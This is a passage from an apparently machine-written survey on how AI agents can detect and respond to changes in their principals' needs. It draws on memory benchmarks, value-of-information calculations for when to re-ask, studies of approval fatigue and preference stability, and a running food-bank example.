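Many of the scenarios also involve changed circumstances, such as a new home or an injury, rather than changed needs. The cyclist with a broken leg, for example, still wants to get to work. The benchmark therefore tests the reasoning an agent needs for extrapolation, but often on an easier problem, because the effect of a broken leg on cycling is much more predictable than the effect of a merger on a board's priorities.

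### Evidence that the agent finds but does not use

Some of these systems retrieved the new information and still answered from the old. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the new evidence 68% of the time, but its answer was still wrong in 79% of those cases. When the request contained a false assumption, 99% of the answers were wrong despite the new evidence.

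When the new remark arrived, LightMem's search for related memories found the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of the old facts it found as needing an update. It therefore kept both the old and new facts, with nothing to show which was current. For direct questions, the old fact came first in the search results 88% of the time and the new one only 5%, probably because a question about cycling is more similar to an old remark about cycling than to a remark about a broken leg.

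Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an outdated fact harms a model's answers when the current fact is also present. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When one statement held the current fact and the other three were irrelevant, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The team then replaced one irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the fact, and accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every error repeated the outdated version. Many of the invented updates contradicted common knowledge (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models' prior knowledge may explain part of the effect.

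*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions, because the old and new versions match the question about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but left the old one beside it. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned old versions further down the list. With no dates shown, those old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also found that an outdated memory can sway an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one.

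The food bank's files contain a lot of this kind of competing information. By June they hold five months of invoices for tins, but the remark about vegetables is only one line in the minutes.

### Settling the conflict when the news arrives

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, settles conflicts when it stores a new remark. It works in three steps.

1. It extracts the possible changes from the new conversation and looks for old memories they might affect. The search covers related topics as well as the same one, so news of an injury leads it to check memories about travel and exercise.
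2. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, replace it, archive it as stale, or mark the matter as unknown.
3. When the user asks for something, the system answers only from memories that are still active. If a request assumes something it has archived, it rejects the assumption.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, against 71% and 55% for Gemini. It usually identified the old fact as out of date but often failed to plan accordingly.

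After the merger, the food bank's agent could label the January priorities "unknown" without having to decide that the board now prefers vegetables. It would then stop treating "volume first" as settled, and the auditor would have a dated record of why.

However, every *STALE* scenario contains a real change. A system that treated all old memories as unreliable could do very well on the first two tests, but in use it would keep telling people that things they still wanted were out of date. A high score on *STALE* is therefore not enough without a test on memories that are still valid.

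### Checking the draft before sending it

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) examines why an agent that knows about a change still plans around the old fact. According to the paper, this happens because the outdated assumption is often left unstated in the text. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas, the draft may suggest a ferry trip without stating that the user lives in Seattle, so a checker that checks the draft's claims one by one finds nothing false. A checker built on GPT-5.5 caught every outdated assumption when the user's question contained one, but only 38% when the request was open-ended.

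Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction. It lists what has changed about the user, checks whether the draft still makes sense given each change, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. In the final version, the system also has to propose a specific change, with dated quotations for the old and new facts. A program checks that the quotations exist and are in the right order.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from retrieved excerpts, and 39.5% of them passed *STALE*'s tests. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised this to 68.6%, and the final version reached 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the last gain.

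Sun and He also measured how the checks affected cases where nothing was wrong. The earlier version lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 72.2% on questions from another memory benchmark. The final version rewrote about 80% of the examples that contained no conflict, mostly by adding a question for the user, and AI judges considered more than half of those questions unnecessary. A variant that makes repairs but never adds questions rewrote 3% of the conflict-free examples and still scored 72.3% on *STALE*. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the checks made no significant difference.

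### Preferences that change after life events

*HorizonBench* (Li and colleagues, current version dated November 19, 2026) comes closer to the food bank's problem because the user's preferences change. A program simulates 360 users who each talk to an assistant for six months, with about 4,300 messages per user. Occasionally, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event at the time but doesn't state the new preferences, though later conversations sometimes show them.

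One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she asks the assistant to comfort her with stories and images. Over the autumn, among other things, her restaurant burns down and she wins a heritage award. She also comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among five replies. The right one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is a vivid story of the kind she used to like.

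None of the 25 models in the main test did well on the 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. When models were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong replies.

All 25 models showed that excess, but it was small. Accuracy averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. Because accuracy was low on both, the test was a hard test of personalisation in general, and outdated preferences account for only part of the difficulty.

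Ten of the models scored below 20%, which may be because of how the team chose the questions. They gave each question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, leaving only 9.4% of the original 45,006. In the remaining questions, the reply that looks best without the history is usually wrong, so a model that falls back on it will do worse than one that picks at random. When the team kept questions that only three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points, although the models still favoured the old preference.

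Replacing the full history with a keyword search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. A message about a fire or a diagnosis shares few words with a later question about how to give encouragement, so the search found the conversation with the life event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for messages drawn at random.

### Newer models with only the relevant evidence

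A model might fail because it overlooks the evidence in a long, six-month history. To test this, Li and colleagues gave two newer models 200 of the questions with only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user explicitly says what changed.

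| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant material didn't help either model, so the length of the history was not the main problem. The one added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, which shows how much they had lost by failing to infer the change. But Astra still got about half the questions wrong after the user had told it the preference, so it also had trouble choosing the reply that fit.

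For 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only evidence of the change, so these questions test prediction most directly. On them, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, the same as guessing, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%.

People can work out most of the answers to these questions. Li and colleagues told three people about a user's old preference and the life event, then asked them to pick the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the evidence or choose among full replies. On the 42 questions where all three people agreed, Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and Astra 33.3%.

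The last row of the table matters for agents that run for months, because they work from notes. The team told both models to write down any preference that had changed and why, and both did worse when they used their own notes than when they used the conversations.

### What simulated users leave out

In *HorizonBench*, a language model invents each life event together with the new preferences it leads to, so the "right" prediction is whatever the model found plausible. Real people react less predictably. After a fire, one restaurant owner might want plans, while another might want stories more than ever. The simulated conversations are also mostly about emotional support, storytelling and romance, which are very different from a task like buying food for a charity.

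The benchmark is also better at detecting when a model misses a change in preferences than when it wrongly assumes one. The replies a model can choose from include one that fits the old preference, but none that would reveal a wrongly assumed change. Yet in the simulation, a life event alters a user's preferences only 15% of the time, a rate the team based on a survey of 160 people. An agent that assumed a change after every event would be wrong 85% of the time.

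If the agent switches to B while the board still wants volume, the food bank loses 0.20 units a day, the same as if the agent stays with A after the board's needs have changed. Staying with A has the advantage that the board approved it in writing.

### Tests with organisations

Many people write an organisation's records, and they don't all have the same authority. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that a company sets in March, revises in June and reverses in September. All three documents stay in the files because nobody removes the old ones. The newest document may be only a proposal, so a memory system that overwrites old facts with new ones can replace an approved decision with a suggestion.

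They tested several systems on OrgMemBench, which has 443 documents from 18 months in one fictional organisation. On questions about decisions that later ones had replaced, their own system, which keeps every document whole with its date, scored 67.7% using GPT-4.1 mini, a small older model. An ordinary search over chunks of the documents scored 66.1%, while Mem0 and Zep, which break documents into separate facts, scored 40.8% and 31.4%. The test has only 73 questions in all, so small differences mean little, but the larger gap makes sense because splitting a decision into facts tends to lose its reasons, its conditions and the name of whoever approved it.

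An agent can store old decisions in full and clearly mark which of them no longer apply. This approach is compatible with both this result and the finding that old facts do harm by being present, since CUPMEM also keeps its outdated memories in an archive.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, simulated a company of 170 employees who discuss five projects in group chats over a year. Some of their 2,400 questions are about rules that a later decision overrides, such as which software tool to use for a service created after a policy update. Systems struggled with questions about time unless the record explicitly marked versions, because dates alone weren't enough. On questions that required tracing a person's work across several chats, accuracy was only 26% even when systems were given all the evidence. Deshpande, Gangal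 and colleagues (2025), in *MEMTRACK*, built an earlier test of the same kind using messages and records from several workplace programs.

Agents do much better when policies are clear and memory is well organised. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), agents that handled employees' requests got 30% right without knowledge of company policy and 88% to 95% with an organised memory of it. The experiment covered ten scenarios and tested whether agents could apply policies, not whether they noticed a policy had changed.

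All of this work is about finding and applying recorded decisions. On June 1, the food bank's agent has to predict a decision the board hasn't made yet, and these tests provide little evidence about how well agents can do this. The results for individuals are the closest substitute, but a board is probably harder to predict than a person because its members may disagree.

### Whether better models will close the gap

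Supporters of extrapolation can reply that these scores are temporary. On *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 22.4% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%. Gemini 4 Argon later scored 63.5% on the part of *HorizonBench* it was tested on, higher than any of the 25 earlier models scored on the full set. According to *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory now updates outdated context correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

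Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-6 Astra is newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and did much worse. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark that deducts points when an answer relies on information that is no longer valid. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports a test of four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on one of Memora's simulated users. They scored between 13 and 25 out of 100 at recalling the user's current information after three months of conversations, about the same as older models. They did better at recommending things that suited the user, scoring 48 to 73. In the original Memora study, 64% of the recommendation errors the team examined came from preferences the user had dropped.

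Patel tested whether a better model or a bigger memory would solve the problem. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of questions about updated facts correctly when it could read the whole conversation, and 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which were limited to 300 characters. But when Patel gave a smaller model 24 times as much space for notes on a much longer conversation, its accuracy stayed at 28%, though this test had only 25 questions. Training a small open model to keep its notes current helped somewhat, raising its score from 7 correct answers out of 78 to 13.

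These results suggest that developers need to train agents specifically to revise what they have stored, rather than count on general ability. This is an engineering problem that they may well solve. The gap between Argon and the people who answered the *HorizonBench* questions is already fairly small on the clearest cases.

Even a perfect reasoner would be limited by the evidence. In the merger example, the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly and was 60% sure of its conclusion. If its estimates were right, it would be wrong in four out of ten such cases. A smarter model with the same meeting minutes would be wrong just as often, unless it noticed more clues or estimated more accurately how mergers affect boards, and there may be few comparable mergers to learn from.

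At 60%, some responses are still clearly worthwhile because they do little harm if the prediction is wrong. The agent can get prices from B, avoid a long contract with A, and draft a new policy for the board to consider. It can also ask, and the less certain the prediction is, the more useful an answer is. Switching the daily order straight away saves 0.04 units a day on average, or 1.2 units over the 30 days until the policy's review. The food bank would save 6 units over that time if the agent knew that the board had changed its mind.

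## The case for asking the principal again

After the merger, the food bank's agent could infer with only 60% confidence that the board preferred fresh food. Supporters of *re-elicitation* would tell it to ask the board. January's policy, the volunteers' ratings and the minutes are evidence of what the board used to want or might want now. The board's own answer counts for more, because the board has the authority to decide what the food bank is for. An agent that asks respects that authority as much as one that keeps to the written mandate, and it doesn't have to wait for the board to notice that the mandate is out of date.

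Asking also works when the other methods have no evidence of a change. Even if every monitor had missed the June change because they relied on a rating form written for January's priorities, a direct question in July would have revealed it.

An agent that asked its principals every morning whether their needs had changed would be of little use, so the case for asking depends mostly on getting the timing right.

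### How often to ask

Suppose each question costs c, including the board members' time and the manager's preparation. The principal's needs change an average of r times a day, and working from an outdated specification loses L a day.

If the agent asks every T days, the questions cost c/T a day. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two questions, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and loses LT/2. With r changes a day, staleness costs rLT/2 a day. The total is

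daily cost ≈ c/T + rLT/2

Asking less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two effects balance, at c/T² = rL/2, which gives

T = √(2c / (rL))

For the food bank, let c be 1 unit, the amount it loses in five days with the wrong supplier, so L is 0.20. If the board changes its mind once every 180 days on average, T is √1,800, or about 42 days.

| Days between questions | Yearly cost of asking | Yearly loss from staleness | Total |
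|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.1 | 1.4 | 53.6 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 18.3 |
| 42 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 17.2 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 18.3 | 22.3 |

The total barely changes between one month and two, so a board that meets monthly could consider the question at every meeting or every other one. A poor estimate of r also does limited harm. If the board actually changes its mind only about once every two years, the best interval is about 85 days, and asking every 42 days makes the total about 25% higher than it needs to be.

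Maintenance engineers use the same formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a hospital's standby generator, which may have failed long before a power cut reveals it. If failures come at random at a constant rate, the exact best interval solves

e^(rT) − (1 + rT) = rc/L

For the food bank, this gives 41 days. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* points out that other failure patterns require a numerical search and knowledge of the pattern. A simple approximation is therefore useful. When the failure rate varies, one method in the chapter sets the frequency of checks in proportion to the square root of the current rate. If a change of mind becomes four times as likely, the agent should ask twice as often.

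The derivation assumes that the board answers promptly and accurately, and that changes are rare enough that two rarely fall between consecutive questions. The chance of two changes in one interval is about 2% here. If the board changed its mind every two weeks, the formula would give an interval of 12 days, and many answers would be out of date before the next question.

If the agent asked a question every 42 days, it would learn of the June change after 21 days on average, and the food bank would lose 4.2 units. That is close to the 3.7 units it would lose with a well-tuned monitor, and the 3.7 doesn't include the effort volunteers put into their daily ratings.

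### Asking after an event

A fixed schedule takes no account of news. Suppose a new director arrives the day after the board has answered a scheduled question, and the chance that the food bank's priorities have reversed as a result is 17.5%. (The figure comes from a survey of individuals, so for an organisation it is only a placeholder.)

This isn't enough to justify switching suppliers. An order from A is now worth 0.825 × 0.70 + 0.175 × 0.50 = 0.665 on average, and an order from B is worth 0.535. But if the agent waits 42 days for the next scheduled question, the expected loss is

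0.175 × 0.20 × 42 = 1.47 units

A question costs 1 unit, so the agent should keep buying from A and ask now.

This is an example of the *value of information*, a concept from decision theory that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents built on language models. The agent first calculates the expected value of its best action given its current beliefs. For each possible answer to a question, it then calculates the value of its best action given that answer, and averages these values by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is this average minus the first result. The agent asks the question that is worth most after subtracting the burden of asking it, or acts without asking if no question is worth the burden. At the food bank, the best action is worth 0.665 a day without an answer and 0.70 with one, so the answer is worth 0.035 a day, or 1.47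 units over 42 days.

The same calculation shows when to ask instead of extrapolating. With 42 days until the next scheduled question, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a reversal is between about 12% and 88%. Below 12%, the agent can stay with A without asking, and above 88% it can switch to B. After the merger, the chance is 60%, well inside this range. Compared with staying with A, switching at once would gain an average of 1.7 units over the 42 days, while asking first would gain 5.0, or 4.0 after subtracting 1 unit for the question itself. If the board can't reply for a week, the agent could buy from B in the meantime, since B is better on average.

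Waiting makes more sense if the next scheduled question is less than about 29 days away. When the director arrives ten days before it, for example, asking early saves only 0.35 units. An early question can also come too soon, because a new director may take months to change anything, so the scheduled questions should continue after the extra one.

The threshold for asking is much lower when an action can't be undone. Suppose the agent is about to sign a one-year contract with A that the food bank can't cancel. If the priorities have reversed, the contract loses 0.20 × 365 = 73 units, so asking before signing is worthwhile even if the chance of a reversal is only 1.4%.

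Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. In the guessing game, a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so an agent should be willing to ask more questions for the diagnosis. The method still depends on the model's own probability estimates, which are often unreliable.

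### A limited number of questions

A board might instead allow the agent a fixed number of questions. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) studies a version of this problem. The agent chooses an option in every round but sees the reward only if it makes a query, and it has a fixed number of queries for the whole job. The paper's method, HYQUE, extends MASTER, and neither method requires advance knowledge of how much the rewards will change.

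1. HYQUE divides the job into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. In each block it starts copies of an ordinary UCB method at random, some for short periods and some for long ones.
2. Each copy begins with a run of queries to learn which options pay best. It then stops querying and chooses options in the same proportions as it did during that run.
3. Two tests compare the rewards with the method's estimates. If either finds a large enough mismatch, HYQUE concludes that the world has changed and starts again with short blocks.
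4. If HYQUE falls too far behind an even pace of queries, it makes extra ones.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is at most

T(KV/B)^(1/3)

Here T is the length of the whole job, K is the number of options and V is the variation budget. If the agent can query in every round, B equals T and the formula becomes the one Besbes and colleagues found for ordinary non-stationary bandits.

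Li and Li also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can guarantee a better rate. Their proof, like that of Besbes and colleagues, uses a setting where the best option changes from one batch of rounds to the next. An agent that makes many queries in one batch has too few left for later ones, but if it makes only a few in each, it can't reliably tell which option is best.

Regret falls with the cube root of the number of queries, so halving it takes eight times as many. But under the simple rule for scheduled questions, twice as many is enough to halve the loss from staleness. If the agent spreads B questions evenly over the job, doubling B halves the time that each change goes unnoticed.

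| What each query provides | The loss shrinks in proportion to | Queries needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate answer about the current need | 1/B | Twice as many |
| One noisy reward, in a world that doesn't change | 1/√B | Four times as many |
| One noisy reward, in a world that changes | 1/B^(1/3) | Eight times as many |

The difference arises mainly because the board's answer gives the agent more information than a rating does. If the board says "nutrition comes first", the question is settled, whereas one volunteer's rating of one crate is weak evidence about which supplier is better. The agent needs many such ratings, and they stop being useful when the world changes. The lower bound also covers the worst case. The food bank would therefore do better to ask the board what it wants than to get one more crate rated.

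HYQUE itself wouldn't help the food bank much. Its guarantee requires B to be large compared with T^(3/4), which is about 84 for a year of daily orders, while the simple schedule uses only about nine questions. Its two tests for change are also so conservative that, by Li and Li's formulas, neither could detect any change within a year.

A fixed allowance can also encourage waste. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) show in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* that in an unchanging world with one clearly best option, the number of queries an agent needs grows only with the logarithm of T. They criticise an earlier method that uses up its whole allowance anyway, and HYQUE also makes extra queries to keep up its pace. In a changing world the agent has to keep asking, but a penalty for each question gives it a reason to leave some of its allowance unused.

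### Preferences worth asking about in advance

The new director gave the agent a reason to ask about something it already had on record. An agent may also have no record of a preference that it can finish today's task without knowing. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies which of these missing preferences are worth asking about.

They give the example of a traveller's seat preference. Asking about it costs 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because the question always costs more than it gains. Over four bookings, though, the answer is worth 0.20. Their method estimates

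value of asking = total expected gain over future tasks − cost of asking

To estimate the gain from asking, the agent checks how knowing the preference would change its choices on sample tasks, then weights each result by how often it expects that kind of task. The drawbacks of asking include the user's effort and the risk of disclosing private information.

The team tested this on 180 simulated users with needs such as travel, shopping and scheduling. The net score in the table is the usefulness of the agent's work over ten tasks, minus a penalty for asking.

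| How the agent chose its questions | Questions asked | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Asked about everything it could | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Asked what a language model thought most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Counted only the benefit to the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Counted the benefit to future tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Knew the answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.06 |

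Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing, and so was letting a language model decide what seemed important. Considering future tasks did slightly better than considering only the current one, but the difference could be due to chance.

The advantage was larger over 20 tasks. Of the missing preferences worth asking about, 34.4% were worth a question only because the answer would be used repeatedly. The current-task rule found 5.1% of these, and the new method found 80.3%. But finding more of them isn't always better. The ideal agent, which knew everything in advance, asked about only 44.9% of them, and about 39% of the new method's questions over ten tasks were unnecessary.

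The simulated users always gave clear answers and never changed their minds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can become stale, and this limits how far ahead an agent should count the benefits of asking. Suppose that knowing whether the board accepts food close to its expiry date improves each order by 0.02 units. If asking carries a penalty of 1 unit, the agent needs 50 orders to make up for it, which takes 50 days at one order a day. If the board changes its mind about this once every 180 days on average, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will do so within those 50 days.

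### Tired and careless answers

All these calculations depend on someone reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives good evidence that people often don't. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a command that looked clearly dangerous but did nothing if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own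 files, but the drop within sessions is what we would expect from fatigue.

A board that gets one question every six weeks is in a very different position from a programmer who gets dozens a day, but its members can still fall into approving "renew the purchasing policy" without discussion. If the board notices a real change only some of the time, asking is worth proportionally less. With an attentive board, the question after the new director's arrival was worth 1.47 units. Asking it is worthwhile only if the board would recognise a reversal at least 68% of the time. If the board were as careless as Anthropic's testers, the question would be worth 0.20 units.

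Fatigue also means that c isn't constant, because each extra question can make people less willing to consider the next one. If including this effect raises c from 1 unit to 4, the best interval doubles to about 85 days.

People seem to engage more when an agent asks about the direction of the work than when it asks about a single step. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for single steps, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. The food bank's agent should therefore ask the board about its priorities, not about daily orders. Anthropic's automated check similarly lets routine actions through and concentrates on those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

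### When people give different answers on different days

Even attentive people can be inconsistent. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They presented some of the choices repeatedly, keeping the facts the same but changing their order and which patient appeared on the left.

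When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, people nearly always gave the same answer. When the choice was controversial, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Answers were less stable when people found the choice difficult. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. This suggests that misclicks explain little of the inconsistency and that adding "Are you sure?" to a question won't do much to fix it.

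The study can't separate the effect of the changed order from possible shifts in people's moods or opinions, and it didn't test different wordings. But an agent that treats every new answer as a change of need will sometimes be reacting to noise.

Suppose the food bank's board gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. With one change every 180 days on average, there is about a 21% chance of a change in the 42 days between questions. If the board says it now prefers nutrition, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it really does at

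(0.21 × 0.86) / (0.21 × 0.86 + 0.79 × 0.14) = 0.62

That is hardly better than the agent's prediction after the merger. If the board gives the same answer on another day, and the two answers are independent, the probability rises to 91%. The agent should therefore ask again before making a large commitment based on a surprising answer. A formal vote after a proper discussion is probably more reliable than one person's choice on a screen, so the agent may not always need to ask the food bank twice.

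### When people don't know what they want

Some people can't answer because they haven't formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a study in which 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Participants could answer directly, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation.

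Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This shows that "I don't know" is often a request for more information, but not that people would have been happy with the sweater, because the study counted any stated preference as a success.

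The team also built a shopping benchmark with simulated users who need this kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When it instead helped users work out their preferences over five turns of conversation, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three types of shopping. Some models asked many questions (GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine), but more questions don't help users who don't know enough to answer them.

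A new board member may be in the same position. If the agent asks whether nutrition matters more than volume, they may not know how many families would go without a box if the food bank bought vegetables. The agent can give them that number, or show them what a week's order from each supplier looks like. Examples may also change what people want, so the agent should choose them carefully.

### How to put the question

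Long and Chilton suggest showing people the stored rule and asking whether to keep it. In their travel example, the agent would ask, "Keep the $100 airport trade-off for future trips?" The question is quick to answer and reminds people of an assumption they have forgotten. But "yes" is the easiest reply, so people may keep an outdated rule out of habit.

Principals find it harder to give approval without thinking when they have to choose between two concrete options. 412 Food Rescue, which redistributes surplus food, took part in research published in 2019 that used such choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, describes how 19 stakeholders each made 45 choices between two possible recipients of a donation. The recipients differed in seven ways, including their distance, the level of poverty and when they had last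 received food. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much weight each person gives to each factor, without asking anyone for a number.

Forty-five choices would be too many for a board to make every six weeks, but two or three might be enough to show whether its priorities have reversed. The agent could also set the old rule beside recent decisions. At the food bank, a question might read:

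*In January, the board put volume ahead of nutrition. Since then it has paid for a second fridge, and staff have bought lettuce from petty cash nine times. The shelves also ran out of food twice in July. For the same money, next week's order could fill 300 boxes with tins or 210 with fresh food. Which would you choose, or what else would you need to know?*

The question has no default answer, and it lets members say they aren't ready to decide. It also includes evidence on both sides. If the agent mentioned only the fridge and the lettuce, it would be inviting the board to confirm what the agent had already predicted. On another occasion, the agent could mention the fresh food first, in case the order affects the answer.

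None of these studies tested a question like this on an organisation's board, so the format is a reasonable guess based on research with individuals. Deciding whom to ask when board members disagree is a separate problem.

If the board replies that it doesn't know, the agent has still learned something useful. It can keep placing daily orders with A, put off any long contract, and bring sample boxes from both suppliers to the next meeting.

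## How often the needs of people, organisations and communities change

The food bank's 42-day interval between questions is based on the assumption that the board changes its mind every 180 days on average. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and the choice between the five answers depends on it.

If the board changes its mind only once a decade, a written mandate with a yearly review loses under 5 units a year, with 1 going to the review and about 3.7 lost while the policy is out of date. An agent that slowly discounts old ratings would lose less than 1 unit a year, but the volunteers would have to rate food every day for ten years to catch one change. If those ratings use up more than about 0.01 units a day, the yearly review loses less overall.

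Continuous tracking works better when priorities shift a little every month, because no single event gives the agent a reason to ask. If priorities hold steady for years and then reverse after a merger or the arrival of a new director, the agent should save most of its questions for such events.

### How often people's preferences change

The best evidence on individuals is the survey that Li and colleagues released with *HorizonBench*. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

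Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, a large move equal to going from neutral to one end of the scale. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this test, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This share depends heavily on the threshold.

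| Ratings had to move by at least | Share of events that counted | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

An agent needs to know only about changes large enough to alter what it should do. Someone whose rating of spicy food drops by one point may still want the same restaurant, so the 69.6% figure overstates how often an agent would need a new specification.

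Some of the movement is probably noise. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more for no lasting reason, 17.5% of events would meet the test without any real change. But simple random noise of that size would put about 70% of events over the two-point threshold and under 2% over the four-point one. The actual figures are 45.7% and 6.6%, so large moves are concentrated in certain events more than simple noise would explain. Those events may have changed people, or some participants may have answered carelessly.

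The 17.5% estimate has no comparison group to help separate these explanations. The survey also recorded planned events that people delayed or cancelled, but Li and colleagues left these out. If ratings changed just as much when a trip was cancelled, the trip can't be what changed them. Participants had also chosen the six preferences they expected the event to affect, and this expectation may have led them to report a change.

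The sample was narrow too. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The study asked about planned experiences, so readers can infer little from the estimate about an unexpected illness or redundancy.

### People's forecasts of their own tastes

People tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they will, so asking them how soon their preferences are likely to change may mislead an agent. Economists call this tendency *projection bias*, and Li and colleagues cite a 2003 paper on it by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin. Participants in Li and colleagues' study forecast their own ratings for every later survey, so researchers can use the data to test for the bias. If it is present, the forecasts should change less from survey to survey than the ratings people later gave. Random noise also makes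 actual ratings vary more than forecasts, so a good test would have to allow for it.

Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that people's underlying tastes stay the same and only seem to change because people gain experience. Someone who learns to enjoy opera after ten performances may have had the same basic tastes all along. This makes little difference to an agent that books tickets, because its record that the person dislikes opera is out of date either way.

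What people say they want can be unreliable even in the short term. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from their later behaviour and drifted over time.

Projection bias is a reason not to let principals set the review date on their own forecast alone. A board that has just agreed on tins may find it hard to imagine wanting anything else. If it thinks its priorities change a quarter as often as they do, the interval formula will make the gap between questions twice as long as it should be.

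### Changes in software requirements

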